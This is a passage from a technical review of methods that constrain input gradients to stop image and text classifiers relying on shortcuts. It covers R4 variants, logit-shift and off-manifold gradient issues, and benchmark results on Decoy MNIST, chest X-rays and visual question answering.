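The paper's formulas for these versions do not quite match the objective, because they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x instead of how large its masked part is. A model that used the shortcut with a constant slope would therefore incur no penalty. Adding the ordinary penalty at x would solve this, because the masked gradient's length anywhere in the region is at most its length at x plus the largest change. Adv-R4 also has trouble with ReLU networks, since the gradient of a raw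 output is constant within each linear piece and gives the search no direction. Wicker and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function when they tested a similar search.

The paper's theory also wrongly assumes that a bound on the gradient over a region bounds the second derivatives there. It uses this assumption to conclude that the output changes by at most Dε(1 + ε/2). The function 0.001·sin(1000x) is a counterexample to the assumption, because its slope is at most 1 but its second derivative reaches 1,000. The mistake is harmless, because the mean value argument gives the tighter bound Dε without the assumption.

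The interval method of Heo and colleagues bounds the output over the whole region, whatever the curvature, so the extra term doesn't support the paper's claim that the method neglects curvature. The paper also argues that, for linear models with k masked features, bounding the output limits the masked weights less tightly, by a factor that includes √k. That factor comes from changing one feature at a time. If all masked features change together within a ball of radius ε, the largest change in output is exactly ε times the length of the masked weight vector, so limiting the change in output also limits the weights. The case for R4 over earlier methods therefore depends on the paper's experiments.

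### Accuracy on six datasets

The experiments use Decoy MNIST with small squares in the corners and a similar dataset of skin images with coloured patches. They also use film reviews, part of ImageNet, and the skin lesions and sugar beet leaves from earlier studies. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples, such as the worst digit class or benign lesions without a patch.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Film reviews | Skin lesions | Leaves |
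|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Penalty on SmoothGrad | 85.3% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Output intervals | 83.7% | 67.5% | – | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Output intervals and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
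| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The paper reports about 20% fewer errors than earlier methods. In this table, the best version of R4 makes between 25% and 56% fewer errors than the best earlier method on each dataset. But the best version varies by dataset, so someone who had to choose one in advance could gain less. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points for Rand-R4 on the leaves.

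On the ImageNet photographs, a pretrained network kept its 99.1% accuracy with Adv-R4, while the gradient penalty lowered it to 95.5%. A score comparing sensitivity to noise in core and irrelevant regions (100 is best) rose from 48.5 with ordinary training to 68.5 with Adv-R4.

Certified ranges of the gradient show how selectively R4 acts. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 reduced the average range to 0.93 for masked features but left it at 39.4 for unmasked ones, compared with 4.4 and 7.7 for the gradient penalty. On the leaves, Cert-R4's ranges were 89 for masked features and 98 for unmasked ones, compared with 4,011 and 4,411 for ordinary training. It therefore flattened the response to the leaf almost as much as the response to the background.

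### Extending R4 to text

For the film reviews, the researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words at random in each test review. They trained a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, and penalised the gradient with respect to the embeddings of irrelevant words. Each embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word and its position.

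Words cannot change by small amounts, so the text versions of R4 replace irrelevant words with others from a list. Rand-R4 chooses replacements at random. Adv-R4 goes through the irrelevant words in order and, for each one, picks the replacement that gives the largest gradient. The mean value argument does not apply here because it requires small gradients along the whole line between two embeddings, and these methods check the gradients only at the ends. The higher accuracy is therefore evidence that the method helps in practice, but it does not guarantee that swapping two words leaves the output unchanged.

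### How many masks, and how accurate?

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that R4 works well with masks on only 20% of the training examples. When the researchers removed masks from Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4's accuracy hardly changed until no masks were left, whereas the gradient-penalty and output-interval methods quickly got worse.

The comparison with the earlier methods is less informative than it appears, because the researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they left weight decay unchanged in a previous trial, the number of masks barely affected the accuracy of any method that used weight decay. They suspected that weight decay was responsible for much of that accuracy, which fits the argument of Heo and colleagues. The earlier methods may have got worse because they had less weight decay rather than fewer masks. This objection does not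 apply to Cert-R4 on Decoy MNIST, where it used no weight decay.

The researchers also damaged the masks in four ways. Enlarging them lowered accuracy the most, because large masks suppress core features too. Shifting masks slightly or moving them far away also lowered accuracy, particularly on the decoy skin images, whose masks are large. Shrinking them had little effect, which is surprising because R4 does not constrain the uncovered pixels of a square, and any one of them still reveals the digit. The researchers conclude that annotators should prioritise the quality of masks over their quantity.

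### Region size, cost and linked features

If a mask is exact, changing the masked features never changes the right answer, so in principle the region can cover their full range. In practice, larger regions make the worst case harder to find and the certified limits looser. On the half-image decoys, Heo and colleagues combined the adversarial search with a gradient penalty and got worst-class accuracies of 30% at a radius of 0.1, 91% at 1, 96% at 3 and 86% at 5.

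A search can also miss damaging changes inside the region. Heo and colleagues replaced the coloured patches in benign skin images with each patch's average colour. This reduced accuracy on these images from 99.0% to 62.2% for models trained with the adversarial search, but only from 98.5% to 81.6% for models trained with intervals. Both results varied by about 17 points between runs. Compared with ordinary training on the skin images, training took 2.2 times as long with intervals, 2.3 times with a gradient penalty, 4.9 times with the search, and 7.0 times with the search and penalty combined.

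Certified training is sensitive to the choice of network. Adding or removing layers quickly reduced Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy, although its masked gradients stayed small. A low certified limit therefore doesn't mean the model has learned the task. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 were less sensitive to changes in depth.

All these methods also assume that masked features can vary while the others stay fixed. If the mask in a house-price model covers total floor area but not living area, lowering the total alone soon produces houses whose living area exceeds their total floor area, and training has to control the model's output for houses that cannot exist.

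A more serious problem arises when unmasked features carry the same information as the shortcut. Heo and colleagues observe that skin images with patches are consistently at a smaller scale than those without, so a network could recognise them even if it ignored the patches. Keeping the masked gradient small cannot prevent this, however large the region over which it is kept small. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* also acknowledges that a model may rely more on other shortcuts once training has suppressed one.

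### Reducing curvature without a penalty

One can penalise the gradient only at the training inputs, rather than check a whole region, and make it change more slowly between them. A lower curvature b lowers br²/2, the most that changing a masked feature by r can change the output. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) lowers the curvature by training with large steps, close to the size at which training becomes unstable.

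Large steps favour minima where the loss is insensitive to the parameters, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this also lowers the largest input curvature on average. One assumption is that a certain ratio, summed over the layers, does not fall as the steps get larger. The ratio compares the size of each layer's input with the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the image. They checked this assumption only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

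They then measured how far a small change to an image could rotate the input gradient, on a scale from 0 for no rotation to 2 for a complete reversal. They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) and a vision transformer (which is built on attention), both trained on a small subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: rotation | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: rotation |
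|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large steps | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

Large steps did nearly as well as the explicit penalty, which made training about four times slower. But the score measures only the gradient's direction, so a model that consistently relied on a shortcut could score perfectly. The theorem compares step sizes but does not give a value for b. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not use masks, so it remains unclear how much large steps would strengthen a penalty on masked features. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) instead uses an explicit penalty based on how fast higher derivatives grow. On MNIST and a two-dimensional task, this penalty produced a flatter function than a standard method that seeks flat minima in the parameters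 did, at similar accuracy.

Large steps can also affect which features a model uses. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large steps reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets and networks, without masks. One of the datasets was a version of the stars and moons in which position pointed to the wrong class in 10% of the training images. They attribute much of the effect to such exceptions, because a network trained with large steps makes confident mistakes on them, which produce large corrections. The original stars and moons dataset has no such exceptions, because position always agrees with the label.

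## How models with the same predictions can have different gradients

A staircase function has the same gradients at the annotated inputs as a model that ignores the shortcut, but different outputs. Conversely, two models can make the same prediction on every real input but have different gradients. A gradient penalty may then reward a change that affects no prediction, or penalize a model that has learned nothing wrong.

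### Adding the same function to every logit

A neural classifier usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits z1 to zK into probabilities:

pk = exp(zk) / Σj exp(zj)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this number can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) to every logit adds ∇g to each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities, the loss and their gradients unchanged.

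The star-and-moon model with weights 1 and 2 has this form if the star's logit is x1 + 2x2 and the moon's is 0. Subtracting 2x2 from both gives logits of x1 and −2x2. The table shows the gradients for a star in a star's corner.

| Output | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Star logit | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Moon logit | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Star logit minus moon logit | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
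| Probability of a star | (0.045, 0.090) | (0.045, 0.090) |

A penalty on the star logit's position entry falls from 4 to 0, but the model relies on position just as much as before. Training can produce such a model unintentionally. Suppose all weights start at zero and a very strong penalty keeps the star logit's position weight at zero. Shape and position are equal in every training image, so the ordinary loss changes the other three weights at the same rate. It raises the star logit's shape weight to 1 and lowers both of the moon logit's weights to −1. The difference between the logits is then 2x1 + x2, so position still has half as much weight as shape.

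Penalizing the gradient of the predicted class's logit is no safer. If the network subtracts its largest logit from all of them, the predicted class's logit is always 0, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Penalizing the gradient of every logit separately works. Adding g shifts all these gradients equally, so it can make their average zero but cannot remove the differences between them, and the gradients of the probabilities depend on those differences.

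Many explanation methods nevertheless use the gradient of a single logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that saliency maps can therefore look very different for two models that behave identically around an input. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, and Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiated log-probabilities in their work on large training steps. The choice of output also affects the speed of a gradient penalty, since penalising the gradient of an output before the softmax saves one of the four passes in a ReLU network. This is safe only if the output is a difference between logits or the penalty covers every logit. People can also exploit the freedom to change gradients without changing predictions to make a model's explanations look harmless.

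### Where the penalty on log-probabilities has no effect

Ross and colleagues' loss avoids this problem by using log-probabilities, but summing them over the classes creates another. With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits, so that p = σ(z). The gradient of the sum is then (1 − 2p) · ∇z, whereas the gradient of the probability itself is p(1 − p) · ∇z. As p moves from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, the first multiplier grows in magnitude from 0 towards 1, while the second shrinks from 1/4 towards 0.

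| Probability p | Multiplier for the probability | Multiplier for the summed log-probabilities (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A penalty on the probability's gradient shrinks where the model is confident, which is the saturation problem. Penalizing the gradient of the summed log-probabilities instead makes the penalty shrink to zero at the decision boundary, where p is 0.5. With weights 1 and 2, an image with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5 lies on the boundary. The penalty is zero there, even though the slightest change in x1 or x2 decides the label and the gradient of p is at its largest, (0.25, 0.5).

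The penalty vanishes at the decision boundary, which is awkward because Ross and colleagues call input gradients "exactly what is required for constraining the decision boundary". This probably does limited harm, because a well-trained network is confident about most of its training images. For two classes, the problem also disappears if the penalty is zero throughout a region. The sum of the log-probabilities determines z except for its sign, so if changing the masked features never changes the sum, it cannot change z either. Penalizing the gradient of z instead would avoid both saturation and the problem at the boundary.

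With three or more classes, a model's predicted class can depend on the shortcut even if the penalty is zero everywhere. The sum of the log-probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the penalty is zero whenever the product stays constant as the masked features change. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a product of 0.014 regardless of how they are assigned to the classes. As the masked features change, the probabilities can shift gradually from one assignment to another, changing the predicted class while the product stays at 0.014. Decoy MNIST has ten classes, so such a solution exists there in principle, though training did not find it.

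Penalising the gradient of each class's log-probability separately would close this gap, but it needs several times as much computation. Ross and colleagues describe penalising the gradients of specific classes as a natural extension, but they did not try it.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Even an output with no such freedom has a gradient that the data only partly determine. If x1 equals x2 in every real input, the functions x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 always agree, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Each gradient splits into a part along the data, in the direction (1, 1), and a part at right angles to it:

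- (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)
- (0, 1) = (½, ½) + (−½, ½)
- (½, ½) = (½, ½) + (0, 0)

The part of the gradient along the data is the same for all three models because it describes how the output changes from one real input to another. The other part describes how the output would change toward inputs that never occur, such as a star in a moon's corner.

Photographs are a less extreme case. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so researchers often assume that real images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) likewise splits a digit classifier's gradients into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. The first part has a visible structure. For a 3, for example, it is negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8. The second part consists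 of scattered spots with no apparent meaning.

In the logistic model, training never changes the difference between the two weights, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data keeps its initial value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose data lie in a flat subspace. The gradients perpendicular to that subspace can be large enough that a small change to the input in those directions changes the predicted label. Smaller initial weights or weight decay reduce these gradients. According to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), gradients perpendicular to the data stay very close to their initial values.

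A large gradient entry for position doesn't show that any prediction on real data would have been different without it, because position never changes on its own in real data. If the model will only see such data, the three functions are equally good.

The same freedom lets a prior select among models that fit the training data equally well. A mask on x2 selects x1 from the three functions without lowering training accuracy. To satisfy this mask, the gradient must include a component off the data, (½, −½). A penalty on the whole gradient would remove that component and select (½, ½), which relies on both features. A gradient that lies entirely along the data is therefore the wrong target when the data never separate the shortcut from the core feature.

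### Do gradients depend on what the model has learned?

The gradients of real networks also look noisy and vary for no obvious reason. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that attributions differ between networks whose training differed only in seemingly unimportant random choices. It also proves that models with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

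In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend at all on what a network has learned. They noticed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it memorises more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

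Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and Grad-CAM's maps changed too. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave maps that still looked right, because multiplying by the image makes its outline visible whatever the gradient is. But the signs of their scores soon became unrelated to the original signs.

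Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a good map may highlight the digit whether or not the network is trained. They built tasks in which only part of the image matters. One task places a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, beside a photograph from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Both methods therefore pass the test, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it may be too weak to tell useful methods from poor ones.

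A gradient penalty needs an explanation that depends on the model's weights, because training could not otherwise change the explanation. But a gradient can depend on the weights and still be large on pixels that don't matter.

### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a measure they call DiffROAR:

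1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive score means that pixels with large gradients are more useful for the task, and random rankings score zero on average. Simple networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on images of clothing. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. At k = 20%, three other standard architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and about 15 after adversarial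 training. Using the gradient of the loss instead of a logit gave similar results, so the freedom to shift the logits does not explain the low scores.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows which pixels a new network can learn from, and that these may not be the pixels the original network used. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image has two halves, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is on top in half of the images.

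Networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet their gradients highlighted both the half with the digit and the half with the pattern. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the top half. Shah and colleagues call this effect "feature leakage", because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, showed the same effect. Adversarially trained networks showed almost none of it.

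The effect can be reproduced with four inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each labelled with the sign of its nonzero entry. The function x1 + x2 classifies all four correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) at each of them. At (1, 0), the second entry adds nothing to the output, but changing it would change the output. The gradient correctly describes the model's sensitivity, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of what decided this prediction. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They showed that in a simplified version of BlockMNIST, a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes can have equally large gradients in every block where the signal might appear.

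A mask that covers the empty entry of each input would penalise x1 + x2 at all four inputs, although the function uses no shortcut. The function x1³ + x2³ gives the same four outputs and avoids the penalty, since its gradient at (1, 0), for example, is (3, 0). The cubic function responds less to faint marks in the empty entry, so the mask still affects predictions on other inputs. But when the object can appear anywhere in the image, a large gradient on a masked background is weak evidence of a shortcut, and removing that gradient may not change any predictions on real data.

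### Why robust models have cleaner gradients

Random initial weights seem to explain little of the noise in the gradients of ordinary image classifiers. Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after training on four image datasets and found that they were uncorrelated, and at least ten times larger after training. The theory of gradients off the data suggests that noise could be left over from the initial weights, but these results don't contradict it, because it assumes that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and covers only the part of the gradient outside that subspace.

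Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the cleaner gradients of robust models to the directions in which those models are robust. Adding small random noise u to an input changes the output by about ∇f · u. The average squared change is therefore proportional to the squared length of the gradient or, if the noise is perpendicular to the data manifold, of the gradient's perpendicular component. So a model's output is insensitive to small changes off the manifold, relative to other changes, exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold.

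Methods for making models robust penalise sensitivity in all directions equally. But a classifier has to respond to some differences between real images, so reducing its sensitivity along the data eventually makes it fit the labels less well. Reducing its sensitivity off the data does not worsen the fit, and Srinivas and colleagues argue that training therefore reduces that sensitivity first. They call the argument informal and do not prove it for deep networks.

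Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. They used a second network to estimate which directions run along the data. Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to noise off the data than along it. As robustness training became stronger, sensitivity off the data fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, both sensitivities and accuracy fell. The gradients looked most like those of an image-generating model when the training strength was intermediate. This happened with both adversarial training and a plain gradient penalty, so penalising every entry of the gradient can also make it easier to interpret.

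A readable gradient may still reveal little about the network it comes from. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from a network trained with a gradient penalty identified which pixels were unimportant to an ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients partly reflect what images of each class look like, which two networks trained on the same images would have in common.

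More recent work connects readable gradients to limits on curvature. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative only for functions with limited slope and curvature. They note that this fits the noisy gradients of ordinary image classifiers and the clearer gradients of robust ones, but they leave the details for images to future work. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with large steps stabilised gradients but often did not stabilise explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. They trace this to the softmax in the attention mechanism, and replacing it restored the benefit.

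Cleaner gradients do not remove the need for a mask. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal and a distractor, which is the part that is statistically independent of the label, and prove that the best possible classifier has no gradient on the distractor. When they added the letter A to handwritten digits as a distractor, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive than an ordinary one to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit. But a shortcut such as the grey square in Decoy MNIST is not independent of the label in the training data, so by this definition it is part of the signal, and a robust network can have a clean gradient concentrated on the square.

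## Whether meeting the constraint changes what the model uses

Staircase functions and shifted logits show that a network can meet a gradient constraint while still relying on the shortcut. Finding out how often ordinary training produces such networks requires experiments that measure behaviour separately from the explanation used in training. The most important measure is accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

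### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and trained networks to identify the clothing. Each dataset had one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the top left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the type of clothing with a probability of 50%, 80% or 95% in the 20,000 training images. One test set kept the same probability, and another had random shortcuts, which matched 10% of the time. The networks were a ResNet18 (a standard convolutional network) trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

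The experiment compared four additions to the ordinary loss, all of which use the outline of the clothing as the annotation:

- Invariance penalises the share of the input gradient that falls outside the object.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the map of gradient sizes and the object's outline.
- Sufficiency trains the network to classify a copy of the image in which a plain average colour replaces everything except the object.
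- Uncertainty trains the network to give every class the same probability when a circle covers the object.

Invariance and Alignment constrain gradients, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training inputs. The two gradient objectives raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points, but increased the object's share of attribution by less than the gradient objectives did.

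All the objectives helped most where the shortcut was strongest, because a network that hardly uses a shortcut has little to correct. The sufficiency objective did best with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which the plain colour removes. It did less well with tints, which also colour the object, and the gradient objectives came closer to it there. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Using all four objectives together improved accuracy in some patch datasets, but often lowered it considerably on images that kept the shortcut. The transformer showed the same pattern but had less room to improve because it started with higher accuracy.

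The star-and-moon model may help explain why Sufficiency and a gradient penalty act differently. With weights of 1 for shape and 2 for position, the model misclassifies a star in a moon's corner. Sufficiency adds a copy of each training star with its position score set to 0. The loss on this copy does not depend on the position weight, so training on it raises the shape weight. Once that weight exceeds 2, the model classifies the misplaced star correctly. A gradient penalty lowers the position weight, but only the ordinary loss strengthens the response to shape. In a deep network, where the response to shape is hard to learn, strengthening it may take longer than weakening the response to position.

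Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, with five training runs for each. Their main results use the weight that gave the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, although an appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Picking the best of five weights on the test set inflates the gain, so the real benefit of the gradient objectives may be less than 1.6 points.

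### Measuring reliance and faithfulness

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on images containing only the object and on images containing only the shortcut, and measured reliance as the difference between the two accuracies. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift in reliance towards the object, again for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The gradient objectives had smaller and less consistent effects.

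This measure favors Sufficiency, because the object-only test images look just like the copies it trains on. A network could learn to use the object on plain backgrounds and the shortcut everywhere else. Similarly, a network trained with Uncertainty can detect when the object is missing and give uncertain predictions only then, while still using the shortcut when the object is present. Accuracy with random shortcuts is better evidence, because those images have ordinary backgrounds and contain both the object and a shortcut.

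Six explanation methods were then used to measure how much attribution fell on the object. The gradient objectives similarly improved the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which do not use gradients.

For faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether an explanation ranks pixels in the order in which they matter to the network. They replaced 5% of the pixels at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. With Li and Mi equal to 1 if the prediction survives step i and 0 if it does not, the score is

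Σi (Li − Mi) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where L stands for the run that starts with the least important pixels, M for the run that starts with the most important, and n is the number of steps. The cube gives early steps much more weight.

The faithfulness scores followed no general pattern. Invariance and Alignment raised them in some cases, mainly for gradient-based explanations of the ResNet18. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance but lowered the faithfulness score for all six explanation methods. With patches that matched 95% of the time, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and the share of attribution on the object, but again lowered the faithfulness scores. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the explanations towards the object more than it had moved the network's behaviour.

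For patches, the fall may be partly due to how the score is calculated. If a network depends on a patch that covers less than 5% of the image, a perfect ranking changes the prediction at the first of 20 steps and scores about 5.5. If it depends on an object that covers 30% of the image and keeps its prediction until the whole object is gone, a perfect ranking scores only 1.8. A network that switches from a small shortcut to a large object can therefore score lower even if its explanations are as faithful as before. This is a less likely reason for the fall with backgrounds, which are not small.

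Dembinsky and colleagues note that their shortcuts are artificial, that they used only plain gradients as the explanation in training, and that they did not jointly tune the four weights of the combined objective. They also question whether tests that replace pixels measure the right kind of faithfulness for networks trained on explanations.

### Chest X-rays

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared gradient penalties with other uses of masks on medical images. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, and in the validation and test data 90% came from the other. A circular mask marked the edges of the image as irrelevant. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the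 X-ray had passed through the patient from the front or the back. Here the annotations were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs.

An 18-layer network was trained ten times with each method. In the table, "overlap" measures how closely the pixels with the largest gradients match the region that the annotation marks as relevant, and 1 is a perfect match. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which is possible because the test data reverse the shortcut.

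| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on summed log-probabilities | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

GradMask penalises the masked gradient of the difference between the two logits. Activation matching trains the network to have similar internal activations for an image and a copy with its irrelevant pixels shuffled. The last method trains on the shuffled copies.

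Viviano and colleagues conclude that better attribution and better generalisation are largely unrelated on real data, although the two were related on an artificial task about counting crosses. But the table is weaker evidence against gradient constraints than this suggests. Ross and colleagues' penalty on summed log-probabilities hardly changed the overlap, so the networks never came close to meeting the constraint. GradMask did change the gradients, and AUC rose on both tasks, although on pneumonia it only reached chance level. The clearest mismatches come from activation matching on pneumonia and from shuffled backgrounds, which improved predictions without improving the gradient maps. These mismatches are a good reason not to judge a network by its saliency map, but they do not show that networks with corrected gradients still use the shortcut.

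GradMask may have done better partly because its penalty, unlike the one on summed log-probabilities, does not vanish at the decision boundary. The range of penalty weights may also have mattered. Viviano and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. However, differences in image and network size make these numbers hard to compare.

When the training data had no shortcut, masks helped little and sometimes did harm. GradMask barely changed AUC, which went from 0.93 to 0.94 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.75 for pneumonia. Activation matching lowered AUC to 0.63 for hearts and 0.60 for pneumonia.

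### Questions about images

Accuracy can also improve for reasons other than the annotations. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that ignores the image and gives the usual answer from training therefore fails.

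Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points, and researchers had credited the gain to better use of the image. HINT trains a model so that ranking image regions by their gradients gives the same order as ranking them by human attention. SCR penalises a model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, and again with random scores.

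| Annotations | HINT: VQA-CPv2 test | SCR: VQA-CPv2 test | HINT: VQA-CPv2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% |

Without either method, test accuracy was 40.1% and training accuracy 84.0%. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss simply stops the model from fitting the usual answers in the training data so closely. To test this, they replaced the extra loss with one that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% test accuracy with this loss applied to 1% of the training data and without any annotations.

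The human annotations did have some effect on the gradients. With them, the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, which was higher than with the other annotations but still low. On VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same between training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% with human annotations and to about 59.5% with random ones, so the human annotations may have limited the damage. The shortcut in VQA-CPv2 lies in the question, whereas the annotations concern the image, so ranking the image regions correctly does not directly stop a model from answering from the question alone.

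Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) repeated the check with random annotations in *VisFIS* and got a different result. Their VisFIS method combines Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment, which Dembinsky and colleagues later examined separately. On three datasets with shifted question types, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, from 31.8% to 34.9% and from 28.8% to 31.2%. With random annotations, it lowered accuracy on all three. Earlier methods, including versions of HINT and SCR, mostly did no better than training without annotations, as Shrestha and colleagues would have predicted.

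The next table shows results for the separate objectives on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the annotations, multiplied by 100.

| Objective | Accuracy under shift | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 8.6 |
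| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1% | 17.3 |
| All four together | 43.8% | 22.7 |

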